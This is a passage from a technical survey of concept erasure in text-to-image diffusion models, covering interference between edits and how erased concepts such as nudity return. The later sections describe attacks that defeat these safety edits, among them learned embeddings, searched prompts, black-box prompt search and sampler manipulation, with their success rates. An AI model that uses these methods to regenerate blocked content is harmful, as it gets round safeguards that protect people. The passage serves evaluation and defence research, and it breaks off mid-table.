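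Fine-tuning has its own version of the problem. Let $h_i$ be the gradient of the erasure loss for target $i$. A training step of size $\eta$ against $h_i$ changes the loss for target $j$ by roughly $-\eta\,h_i^{\top}h_j$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the inner product is negative and the loss for $j$ goes up, so progress on one target costs progress on the other. Deng and colleagues use a technique from multi-task learning called gradient surgery. When two gradients conflict, they replace $h_i$ with

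$$h_i^{\star}=h_i-\frac{h_i^{\top}h_j}{\|h_j\|^2}\,h_j .$$

The new vector is perpendicular to $h_j$, so a small step along it leaves the loss for $j$ roughly unchanged. This protects only the concepts in the current training batch, four at a time in the experiments.

When requests arrive one by one, small side effects can also add up. Call the change that the $i$-th edit makes to the matrix $\Delta_i$. After $N$ edits, the output for an unrelated embedding $c$ has moved by the sum of all the $\Delta_i c$, and the squared length of that movement is

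$$\Big\|\sum_i\Delta_i c\Big\|^2=\sum_i\|\Delta_i c\|^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(\Delta_i c)^{\top}(\Delta_j c).$$

For 100 edits, the first sum has 100 terms and the second has 9,900. If the edits are equal in size and push $c$ in unrelated directions, the second sum is close to zero, and together they move the output only about ten times as far as one edit would. If they all push in the same direction, they move it 100 times as far.

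*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the pushes tend to line up. The operator usually redirects every celebrity to the same replacement, "person", so any prompt whose embedding overlaps with "person" can trigger all the edits a little. Successive edits also write to overlapping output directions.

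The same build-up can spoil earlier erasures. An early edit may have redirected "Tom Cruise" to the output for "person", but each later edit can shift the outputs for both. The prompt "Tom Cruise" might then produce the celebrity again, or something that is neither him nor a generic portrait.

### Ten, twenty or sixty targets at once

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, tested how erasing more objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MACE affects the objects meant to be kept. They chose 130 ImageNet objects that the unedited model draws well (a classifier recognised 97.37% of its pictures) and set 100 aside to keep. They then erased 10 or 20 of the others and generated eight images of each kept object. The classifier recognised the right object in 92.87% of the 800 images after ten erasures, but in 79.87% after twenty. They call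 this percentage domain-specific accuracy.

This score measures collateral damage to the objects MACE was supposed to preserve. The fall means that the preserved object, such as a pineapple or a goldfish, was no longer recognisable in about 100 more pictures. It is not evidence that any erased object came back. MACE mostly kept the erased objects out, as the classifier still recognised them in only 5.0% of their images after ten erasures and 7.2% after twenty, a difference of a few pictures.

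The damage also crossed from one kind of concept to another. These are the results for MACE, in per cent:

| Erased | Kept objects recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | Erased objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | 92.87 | 83.87 | 5.00 |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | 81.25 | 81.62 | 8.75 |
| 20 objects | 79.87 | 81.00 | 7.23 |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | 59.12 | 76.62 | 5.26 |

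Erasing ten celebrities hurt the objects the model was meant to keep almost as much as erasing ten more objects did. Tu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to similarity: celebrities share the features of "person", so a model that suppresses enough celebrities gets worse at drawing people in general. That is plausible for faces, but it doesn't explain why erasing celebrities would harm objects such as pineapples. Shared weights are a simpler explanation for the harm to objects.

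Their remedy, SuPLoRA, groups similar targets, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird". Each group gets one small adapter, a product of two matrices $AB$ that the method adds to the existing weights. Training changes only $A$. The team fixes $B$ in advance to give zero for inputs in the subspace of the broader category, so no change to $A$ can alter the model's response to "bird" itself. With SuPLoRA, recognition of the kept objects fell from 93.38% after ten erasures to 82.50% after twenty. The method helps at both sizes, but its loss of 11 points is close to MACE's 13, so it removes little of the downward trend.

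The longest list in that study had 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four words for sexual content. After erasing all of them, ESD-u left only 1.25% of the erased objects recognisable, but also only 7.6% of the kept objects and 0.5% of the kept celebrities. SPM barely distinguished between erased and kept objects, leaving 65.0% of the erased ones and 63.5% of the kept ones recognisable. For MACE, the figures were 9.2% of erased objects and 50.6% of kept ones. ESD is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its developers designed it for one target, and Tu and colleagues had to adapt it by drawing a random target at each training step.

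Deng and colleagues report a case in which most methods failed to erase the targets. They used SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion 1.4, erased the ten classes from the original ESD test all at once, and scored the results in much the same way as that test:

| Method | Erased objects recognised (%) | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 87.2 | 31.6 |
| ESD | 77.8 | 31.5 |
| STEREO | 72.2 | 30.7 |
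| AdvUnlearn | 69.3 | 30.4 |
| SPM | 68.4 | 31.5 |
| MACE | 64.3 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 22.3 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 22.2 |

UCE and RECE scored zero because their edited models no longer produced usable pictures of anything. Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, left 8.2% of the erased objects recognisable and had a CLIP score of 30.6.

When the ESD team erased the same classes one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u left 12.6% recognisable on average. The figure rose to 77.8% when ten were erased at once from SDXL, but the change of model may explain part of the rise. Deng and colleagues give no result for erasing a single object from SDXL with the older methods. ESD also barely changed the CLIP score, which suggests that the edit had little effect. On Flux 1.0, a newer model with a different architecture, every older method left at least 75% of the erased objects recognisable. Much of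 this could be because the methods' settings don't transfer between models.

Deng and colleagues' scaling experiment, which compares 5, 10, 15 and 20 erased objects, comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of targets. As the list grew, the older methods left more of the erased objects recognisable and became easier to defeat with adversarial prompts. A separate audit that bypasses the prompt also found stronger traces of the objects. AVCE got worse much more slowly. Deng and colleagues attribute the trend to interference, though their text gives the trend's direction but not its size. The longer lists also contain different objects, some of which may be harder to erase regardless of the list's length.

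### One request after another

The hardest test of accumulation comes from Wu and colleagues, who erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in sequence. Each edit started from the weights that the previous one had left. At the end, the team generated images from five prompts for every erased celebrity and for 100 celebrities to be kept, then asked a vision-language model to name the person in each image. They also generated pictures for 1,000 everyday COCO captions. CEASE is the method that the paper proposes:

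| Method | Erased celebrities named (%) | Kept celebrities named (%) | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 22.0 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| AC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.3 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 22.1 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 26.2 |

After editing with UCE and RECE, both models produced black images or noise, for street scenes as well as for celebrities, so they would score perfectly on a test that checked only the targets. One run of RECE, with three rounds of editing per request, failed at request 61 because the solver couldn't invert a matrix. AC's failure would be easier to miss, because its everyday images still matched their captions fairly well even though none of the celebrities it was supposed to keep were recognisable.

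For most methods, the earlier targets did not return. With UCE, RECE and SPEED, later edits undid the redirection of "Tom Cruise" to a generic portrait, but the prompt then produced noise rather than his face.

ESD is the possible exception, with 23.0% of the celebrities it was meant to erase still recognisable. But Wu and colleagues report recognition only after the hundredth edit, so we can't tell whether ESD never erased these celebrities or later edits restored them. They also gave ESD 200 training steps per request, compared with 1,000 in the original paper. When they repeated the sequence on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same architecture as 1.4, 79.2% of the celebrities were still recognisable. Such a large difference suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of the run. Checking each celebrity right after its own edit, and again at the end, would show whether any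 of them returned.

The best evidence for the interference explanation comes from switching parts of CEASE on and off. CEASE is SPEED with two extra constraints. SPEED already restricts each edit so that it barely changes the outputs for a fixed list of retained concepts. The first constraint extends this protection to the replacement word, so that no edit can change the output for "person". The second finds the main output directions of all past edits and, when those edits noticeably affect the current target, removes these directions from the new edit. Here is what each contributes:

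| Version | Kept celebrities named (%) | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| SPEED | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| With the replacement protected | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| With past directions removed | 63.7 | 59.7 |
| With both (CEASE) | 65.9 | 46.2 |

Protecting a single word reverses most of SPEED's decline, which strongly supports the claim that the shared replacement causes much of it. The explanation works less well for other methods. Wu and colleagues also measured the accumulated change in the value matrices. On everyday captions, UCE's change was slightly smaller than CEASE's, even though UCE produced far worse pictures. UCE also edits the key matrices, which this measurement leaves out.

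CEASE erases less thoroughly than SPEED. The difference is small on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on version 2.1 the vision-language model could still name 34.2% of the erased celebrities after CEASE, compared with 12.2% after SPEED. Some of CEASE's advantage in preservation may come from changing the model less.

### A method that hardly suffers from extra targets

Not every method gets worse as more concepts are erased. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) erased seven kinds of harmful content, first separately and then all together. For each kind, they used 60 I2P prompts that an existing classifier had ranked as especially toxic. The safety rate is the share of images that a vision-language model labelled safe or only partly unsafe. Images unrelated to the prompt count as failures. People agreed with the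 model's labels 82.6% of the time.

The averages over the same seven concepts, in per cent, were:

| Method | Erased separately | Erased together |
|---|---|---|
| EBSG | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| SAFREE | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| RECE | 37.6 | 29.1 |
| UCE | 33.8 | 35.2 |

The unedited model scored 35.0%. UCE had not improved on that, so its steady score is no evidence that it handles several targets well. EBSG, the method Kil and colleagues propose, had improved on it and kept nearly all of that improvement. A difference of half a point is about two images out of 420.

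Like SLD, EBSG changes the sampling process and leaves the weights alone. At each step, it checks whether the prompt is pulling the image towards an unwanted concept. If so, it identifies the affected parts of the image and steers them towards a safe alternative, such as a clothed person instead of a naked one. When several concepts are active, each location receives only the correction for the concept that matches it best, so corrections don't add up at the same location. Because the weights don't change, nothing accumulates from one request to the next.

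SAFREE also works at sampling time, but its score fell by almost 13 points. It removes the part of the prompt's embeddings that lies in a subspace of unwanted meanings. A longer list of concepts to erase presumably makes that subspace larger, so the method removes more of the prompt's legitimate content. Kil and colleagues attribute most of the fall to images that were no longer related to the prompt, which fits this explanation.

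EBSG's average safety rate stayed stable, but the rates for individual categories changed more. The rate for illegal activity rose from 46.7% to 65.0% when EBSG erased all seven kinds of harm together, while the rate for sexual content fell from 98.3% to 88.3%. Seven is a small number of targets, and kinds of harm overlap, so guidance against self-harm may also catch something in a violent scene. A list of 100 unrelated faces would not offer that advantage. Still, the comparison shows that several targets need not interfere with each other when a method keeps their corrections separate. To do this, EBSG needs about 5.3 times the usual computing time per image.

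### Erasing a pair but not its parts

Sometimes only the combination of two concepts is unwanted. An operator may want a model to be able to draw children and to draw wine, but not children drinking wine. Adding "child" and "wine" to the list of targets would stop such pictures, but it would also remove two ordinary concepts. The edit has to make the two less likely to appear together while leaving the model able to draw each one alone or with other things, such as a child with a glass of milk.

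Cross-attention makes it difficult to erase a combination, such as a child with wine, without erasing the individual concepts. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ process one token at a time, so an edit to them can treat "wine" differently near a child only if the embedding for "wine" already reflects the child. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a token's embedding depends only on that token and those before it. The embedding for "wine" therefore reflects the child in "a child drinking wine" but not in "wine in the hands of a child", where only "child" and any later tokens reflect both. Even when the embedding for "wine" does reflect the child, it is similar to the embedding for "wine" without a child, and least-squares edits handle similar embeddings badly.

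*Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (ICLR 2025) treats erasing a combination of concepts as a separate problem and proposes a method called concept graph-based high-level feature decoupling (CoGFD). A language model first builds a graph of concepts and their logical relations, which CoGFD uses to find different combinations that express the same theme. For example, blocking one phrase about a child with wine would achieve little if the model could still generate a toddler with a beer. CoGFD then weakens the link between the high-level visual features that occur together in those combinations, aiming to leave each concept's own features in place. In the paper's experiments, it suppressed the unwanted combinations with little harm to the individual concepts.

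However, an edited model may depict two things together less often because it leaves more out of every scene, as the model edited with Receler did in the benchmark by Moon and colleagues. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of two things appears independently at the rates from that benchmark, 56.4% before the edit and 49.7% after it. Both would appear in 32% of the unedited model's images and 25% of the edited model's, a drop of more than a fifth even though the edit did not target the pair. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to count how often each part appears in images prompted for both, and measure how well the model still draws harmless pairs.

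## Can a different text input bring the concept back?

People or language models wrote most of the prompts discussed so far without seeing how the erased model responded. A more determined user can search for an input that works by trying one, checking how close the result comes to the target, adjusting the input and trying again. How well this works depends partly on how much of the model the user can see.

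### Why blocking one phrase leaves others open

Two different phrases can make a model draw the same concept. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights $W=[1\;\;1]$, so its output is the sum of its inputs, and an output of 1 makes the rest of the model draw a church. If the phrase "a church" has the embedding $(1,0)$ and some other phrase has the embedding $(0,1)$, both give 1, so both produce a church.

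Now an operator wants to send $e=(1,0)^T$ to 0 while changing $W$ as little as possible. The smallest edit that does this is

$$W' = W-\frac{(We)\,e^T}{\|e\|^2}=[1\;\;1]-[1\;\;0]=[0\;\;1].$$

"A church" now gives 0, but the other phrase still gives 1. For any input $u$, the edit subtracts $(We)(e^Tu)/\|e\|^2$ from the output, which is zero whenever $u$ is perpendicular to $e$. The erasure would therefore look perfect if we tested only "a church".

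The operator could find the second phrase and block it in the same way, which gives $W''=[0\;\;0]$. Then no input produces a church or anything else.

The $W_K$ and $W_V$ in real cross-attention layers are also linear maps. UCE solves a similar problem, with preserve terms in place of the "as little as possible" requirement. ESD doesn't look for the smallest edit, but it starts from the old weights and trains on the target phrase, so little in its training would change the response to inputs unlike that phrase.

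A real embedding has 768 numbers instead of two, which leaves more room to block several phrases without flattening the whole layer but also creates more directions for an edit to miss. Because real embeddings share a large component, blocking one phrase also partly blocks others. Two embeddings will rarely give identical keys and values in every layer, although similar keys and values may be enough to produce a similar picture. A prompt also has to pass through the text encoder, and an embedding that evokes the target might exist without any string of words that produces it.

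### Learning a new word

Textual inversion avoids part of that last restriction. Researchers developed it to personalise image models. From a few pictures of a particular cat, for example, it learns an input embedding for a made-up word that makes the model draw that cat. The model's weights stay fixed.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used it to test seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They assumed a person who has the erased model's weights, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures of the target, but does not alter the weights. The test varies only the new word's embedding. For objects and celebrities, it measures how often a classifier recognises the target in 500 images. These are the averages over the ten objects from the original ESD test and over two celebrities, Brad Pitt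 and Angelina Jolie, in per cent:

| Method | Objects: by name | Objects: learned word | Celebrities: by name | Celebrities: learned word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| AC | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
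| SLD (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

Every method does much worse against the learned word. In a test of artists' styles, 50 participants rated how closely the images resembled an artist's real work on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7. The number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the unedited model. The comparison with the unedited model overstates the recovery, because the learned word directly represents nudity, while many of the I2P prompts only imply it.

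The paper's claim that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented" goes further than its results. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches and English springer spaniels, the classifier found neither in any image generated from the learned words. After Selective Amnesia had erased chain saws, the classifier found them in only 2.0% of images. The models may have lost these objects, or the search may have missed a word that would have worked. Standard textual inversion also failed against negative prompts and SLD, so the team had to adapt it to each.

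Pham, Marshall and colleagues conclude that the methods act much like input filters, which block the target's name but let through other inputs that produce it. As evidence, they show that a word learned from a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produces his style in the unedited model. The made-up layer behaves the same way, since $(0,1)$ gives 1 both before and after the edit. However, their evidence consists of sample pictures for one style, and whether textual inversion partly reteaches the model the concept is a separate dispute.

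### Searching among real words

A typical hosted image service accepts text but not learned embeddings, so several tests from 2023 and 2024 search for prompts made of tokens already in the model's vocabulary. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D (Prompting4Debugging) need the erased model's weights to guide the search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that they need this privileged access but still treats the results as evidence of a fundamental weakness. Ring-A-Bell needs only the model's text encoder. All of these tests measure the share of prompts for which a classifier detects the erased concept in the generated image.

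*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. After ESD had erased churches, a plain prompt still produced one 16% of the time. Ring-A-Bell raised this to 30%, P4D to 58% and UnlearnDiffAtk to 68%. For nudity, the rate rose from 14% to 26%, 75% and 80%, respectively. The two tests that use the model's weights, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, recovered both concepts far more often than Ring-A-Bell.

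More recent work suggests that such access may be unnecessary if the searcher is patient. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, tested five erased models by submitting prompts and looking at the images that came back. They could vary only the wording, and they allowed up to 100 images for each of 200 starting prompts from I2P. A nudity classifier that had not guided the search then judged the results. The table gives the share of starting prompts that led to nudity, in per cent:

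| Method | Original prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Black-box search |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6 | 60 | 99 |
| ESD | 46 | 61 | 95 |
| MACE | 12 | 22 | 97 |
| SPM | 46 | 68 | 99 |
| Receler | 26 | 70 | 99 |

The original prompts produced nudity in the unedited model 50% of the time, and the search produced it in erased models about twice as often.

These rates are not comparable with single-try rates. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of producing the target, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be $1-0.95^{100}\approx 99\%$. The last column therefore shows how likely a persistent user is to get at least one such image, but is a poor measure of how reliably a given prompt works. The searches used about 32 images per starting prompt on average. Repeated attempts also give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. When Komaei Koma and colleagues also required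 the image to match the starting prompt and look good, the rates fell to between 28% and 72%. They didn't run the same search on a model that had never learned to draw nudity, which would have shown how many successes come from other causes.

A smaller test on golf balls gives a clearer contrast for Receler. After erasure, none of 50 prompts containing the words "golf ball" produced one, but the search brought golf balls back for 92% of the prompts. With UCE, the plain prompts still produced golf balls 88% of the time, so the rise to 100% with the search adds little evidence. As with Mario, some of Receler's failures may show only that the model can draw a small white ball with dimples when a prompt describes one.

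The prompts from the black-box search are also ordinary readable text. A gibberish detector flagged only 26% of them, compared with all of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 51% of the original I2P prompts. An operator who used the detector as a filter would therefore reject a larger share of the original I2P prompts than of the prompts found by the search.

### Training against the search

The main reply has been to run such a search during erasure and train the model against whatever it finds. The procedure alternates between two problems:

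$$c_{\mathrm{adv}}=\arg\min_{c}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(c;\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{era}}(\theta;c_{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when input $c$ makes the current model produce the target, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{era}}$ is low when the model no longer produces it from the inputs found. This repeats the step of finding and blocking the second phrase in the made-up layer, with the same risk to everything else the model generates.

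The methods differ mainly in how extensively they search for text inputs that bring the concept back. RECE uses only three derived embeddings and finishes in seconds. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), uses about 800 and usually trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net. STEREO finds its inputs with textual inversion. Receler trains its erasers and a set of learned prompts against each other in turn.

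Yin and colleagues compare these methods with their own, S-GRACE, which trains the text encoder in about four minutes. The results for nudity show what each method gains and loses. The middle columns are recovery rates in per cent, mostly from 142 I2P prompts, and the CLIP score and FID come from everyday COCO captions:

| Method | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | CLIP score | FID | Minutes |
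|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.3 | 100.0 | – | 31.3 | 14.1 | – |
| ESD | 14.0 | 80.0 | – | 30.1 | 14.4 | 40 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 65.5 | – | 31.0 | 14.5 | under 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 21.1 | 57.8 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 1,170 |
| STEREO | 3.5 | 31.0 | 5.6 | 30.2 | 15.7 | 40 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 12.7 | 59.9 | 29.4 | 15.0 | 4 |

The table mixes the team's own re-runs of rival methods with figures from other papers, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are informative. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds 80% of the time against ESD, which has no adversarial training, and 21% of the time against AdvUnlearn. RECE loses little image quality but offers little protection. The attack still succeeds against it 65% of the time, and for Van Gogh's style it succeeds more often against RECE (64%) than against ESD (36%).

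Erased objects are harder to bring back than erased nudity. Across churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and tench (a kind of fish), UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 30% to 68% of prompts against ESD, 10% to 54% against RECE and 2% to 14% against AdvUnlearn. Each rate is based on about 50 prompts.

AdvUnlearn and STEREO are weakest against different attacks. AdvUnlearn resists searched prompts fairly well, but textual inversion gets past it more than half the time. STEREO blocks textual inversion almost completely, yet searched prompts still succeed 31% of the time. Searched prompts can succeed where textual inversion fails, even though they are limited to existing tokens and textual inversion can choose any embedding, because the two attacks change different things. Textual inversion learns the embedding of a new word, while UnlearnDiffAtk adds several tokens to a prompt that may already hint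 at nudity. Yin and colleagues say STEREO resists textual inversion because it was trained on embeddings from that method. AdvUnlearn's training search uses the same kind of objective as UnlearnDiffAtk. Both defences seem to work best against searches like the ones they trained on.

A later search can also recover a concept that an earlier one mostly missed. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered Van Gogh's style from AdvUnlearn for only 2% of prompts. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different search called RECORD, which also uses the model's weights and varies only the prompt's tokens. In that paper's test, the recovery rate for the same style on AdvUnlearn rose from 0.8% to 33.0%. The two studies differ in more than the search, so the gap between 2% and 33% is only a rough guide to how much the search matters.

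Beerens and colleagues also argue that an embedding that defeats AdvUnlearn must exist, because if only the text encoder has changed, the U-Net still responds as before to the vectors that the old encoder produced for "Van Gogh". AdvUnlearn can make those vectors harder to reach from a typed prompt, but the U-Net will still turn them into a painting in his style.

Yin and colleagues suggest that the training misses inputs a later search finds because a thorough search takes too much computation. Each step of the inner search estimates a loss from random noise samples, and more samples make the search slower but more accurate. In their test on three partly erased ESD models, the images matched the target with an average CLIP score of 26.2 with 100 samples per search, 25.0 with ten, and 23.8 with one. A defence that trains on poor examples of the target may leave better ones untouched. AdvUnlearn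 limits the samples at each step and still takes 19.5 hours.

S-GRACE gets more from a single sample by also keeping each input close in meaning to the target's name. This works much less well for broad targets. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded on 38% of prompts for violence and 73% for illegal activity. The inputs S-GRACE found during training often did not depict those concepts.

The image-quality scores understate how much these defences damage other content. *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows sample images from models in which AdvUnlearn, AGE or STEREO had erased nudity. Given the prompt "A person", the models failed to produce a person. Some of the low recovery rates for nudity may therefore reflect this damage rather than precise erasure. Yin and colleagues found an extreme case with S-GRACE. When they removed either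 of the terms that limit damage to other content, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell to 0%, but the CLIP score fell to about 16 and the model could no longer produce coherent pictures.

### How far is the text route closed?

Defences come closest to preventing this when the target is narrow, such as one painter or one kind of object, and the user can only submit text. In those cases, the better defences hold the success rates of several known prompt searches to a few per cent, although RECORD's result for Van Gogh shows that a low rate can depend heavily on which search is used. For nudity, the lowest success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk in the comparison by Yin and colleagues is still 12.7%. The problem remains largely unsolved for violence and illegal activity.

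Someone who has the weights and can insert a learned embedding is harder to stop. STEREO's 5.6% is the only low figure reported here for this kind of attack, and it covers one concept. It is a real improvement on AdvUnlearn's 57.8%, but it doesn't justify releasing a model's weights on the assumption that nobody will find an input that brings the concept back. Lu and colleagues ran several kinds of test on the same models, including some that went beyond text inputs.

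The black-box search is the most relevant threat to a hosted service, and it is also the attack against which defences have been tested least. Of the five methods that Komaei Koma and colleagues tested, only Receler trains against adversarial inputs, and it failed for 99% of the nudity prompts. They did not test AdvUnlearn, RECE or STEREO. They also assumed that the service would return up to 100 images per starting prompt without intervening, so the search would be less effective if the operator limited repeated attempts.

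## Can the concept return without a new text input?

The searches in the last section changed only the words or embeddings that go into an erased model. Someone who has the weights can instead keep the prompt, or leave it empty, and change the sampling process. They might supply part of the image, run the first steps with the original model, change the noise, or alter the network's internal activations.

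Lu and colleagues tried most of these routes on the seven erasure methods that had passed their plain-prompt test. Five are familiar (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE and STEREO), and the other two, gradient ascent and Task Vector, are cruder. Gradient ascent runs ordinary diffusion training on 500 pictures of the target but reverses the sign of the loss, so the model gets worse at denoising such pictures. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then subtracts 1.75 times the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

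### Giving the model part of the picture

The masked-image and completion tests involve no search. In the masked-image test, the unedited model generated a picture of the target, the team blanked out a square in the middle, and the erased model filled it in. In the completion test, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest with the same prompt.

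The table shows the percentage of cases in which a classifier's top answer was the erased object. It includes two text searches on the same models for comparison. The last column gives the same measure for concepts each model should have kept.

| Method | Plain prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Masked image | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Kept concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
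| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

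The plain-prompt and ten-step figures come from the preprint of May 2025.

The high scores in the masked-image column are weak evidence that erased concepts returned. The unedited model scored 77.7% on this test, and all seven erased models scored within 16 points of it. But the hole covered only 19% of the picture, so a classifier given the whole image can recognise a church from what surrounds the hole, whatever the model generates inside it.

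Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the masked area alone, which separate the methods better. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u and UCE have almost the same recognition rate, but ESD-u's output in the masked area matched the target much less well. UCE and Task Vector probably restore part of the missing object, but there is little evidence that STEREO does.

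The half-finished images are more informative. The early steps settle the composition, so after ten steps the latent holds a blurred outline of, for example, a church. A model that had lost the ability to denoise churches should fail to sharpen that outline, but the UCE model produced the target from such outlines 62.1% of the time. This is expected, because UCE doesn't change the layers that turn a blurred outline into a detailed image.

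UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, so an operator who relied on that test alone would have rated RECE slightly more robust than Task Vector. But when the original model ran the first five generation steps, RECE went on to complete the target concept in 36.5% of images, compared with 2.4% for Task Vector.

The most puzzling result is that STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after five original steps to 21.2% after ten, far more than the reported spread of one or two points. The edited model apparently almost never starts drawing the target but can finish it about a fifth of the time. Gradient ascent stayed at 3.2% after ten steps. Both methods also did the most damage to kept concepts, which were recognized about 52% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for ESD, RECE and UCE.

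Excluding the tests with masked images, textual inversion remains the strongest overall, though other tests sometimes recover an object when textual inversion does not. The ESD models may also erase concepts less thoroughly than they could, because the team trained them for 200 steps instead of the 1,000 in the original ESD recipe.

### Adding noise along the way

Samplers differ in how much fresh randomness they add after the start. In DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), a standard sampler, each step computes

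$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta+\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t .$$

Here $\hat z_0$ is the network's current estimate of the clean latent, $\epsilon_\theta$ is its noise prediction, and $\epsilon_t$ is new random noise. The noise schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from 1 for a clean latent to nearly 0 for pure noise. With $\sigma_t=0$, the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. A setting $\eta$ normally scales the new noise from 0 (none) to 1.

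Lu and colleagues raised $\eta$ to as much as 1.85. At such values the term under the second square root can become negative, so they took its absolute value. The idea is that an edit may steer each step away from the target without removing the model's ability to generate it. Adding enough random noise might then move the latent to a point from which the remaining steps still produce the target.

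The results for three of the methods, again in per cent, were:

| Sampling | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM with $\eta=1$ | 13.8 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| DDPM, an older sampler that always adds noise | 13.0 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Extra noise, up to $\eta=1.85$ | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

The first two rows may matter more than the third because they use ordinary settings, and the target still came back far more often than the few per cent seen with plain prompts and no added noise. If these rates come from single images, the usual test partly measures the choice of sampler, and a user could undo some of the erasure by picking a different sampler from a menu.

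The extra noise contributes less than the table suggests. For each prompt, the team tried 24 combinations of noise settings and used CLIP to choose the image that best matched the target. ESD-u's rate for plain prompts is 1.0% per image. At that rate, 24 independent tries would produce at least one success about 21% of the time, not far below the measured 27.7%. The same calculation for UCE gives 66%, three times the measured rate, so the tries are clearly not independent. Still, a best-of-24 rate can't be used to estimate how often a single noisy run would succeed.

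The paper's appendix also sketches a proof that added noise gives the target a probability above zero. This is true but proves very little, because Gaussian noise gives almost every possible latent a probability above zero, including latents that the network has never learned to produce. The sketch also assumes that the erased model retains a weak signal of the concept, which is the point in dispute.

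A related test adds a push in a chosen direction. The team trained a small classifier to recognise the target in noisy latents. At each sampling step, they computed how the latent would have to change for the classifier to become more confident, and moved it that way:

$$z_t\leftarrow z_t-s\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{z_t}\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(z_t,t),1\big).$$

The classifier is $f$, the strength of the push is $s$, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a loss that is low when the classifier is confident that the target is present. The Lu and colleagues results for this test, alone and combined with extra noise, are again in per cent:

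| Method | Extra noise | Classifier push | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
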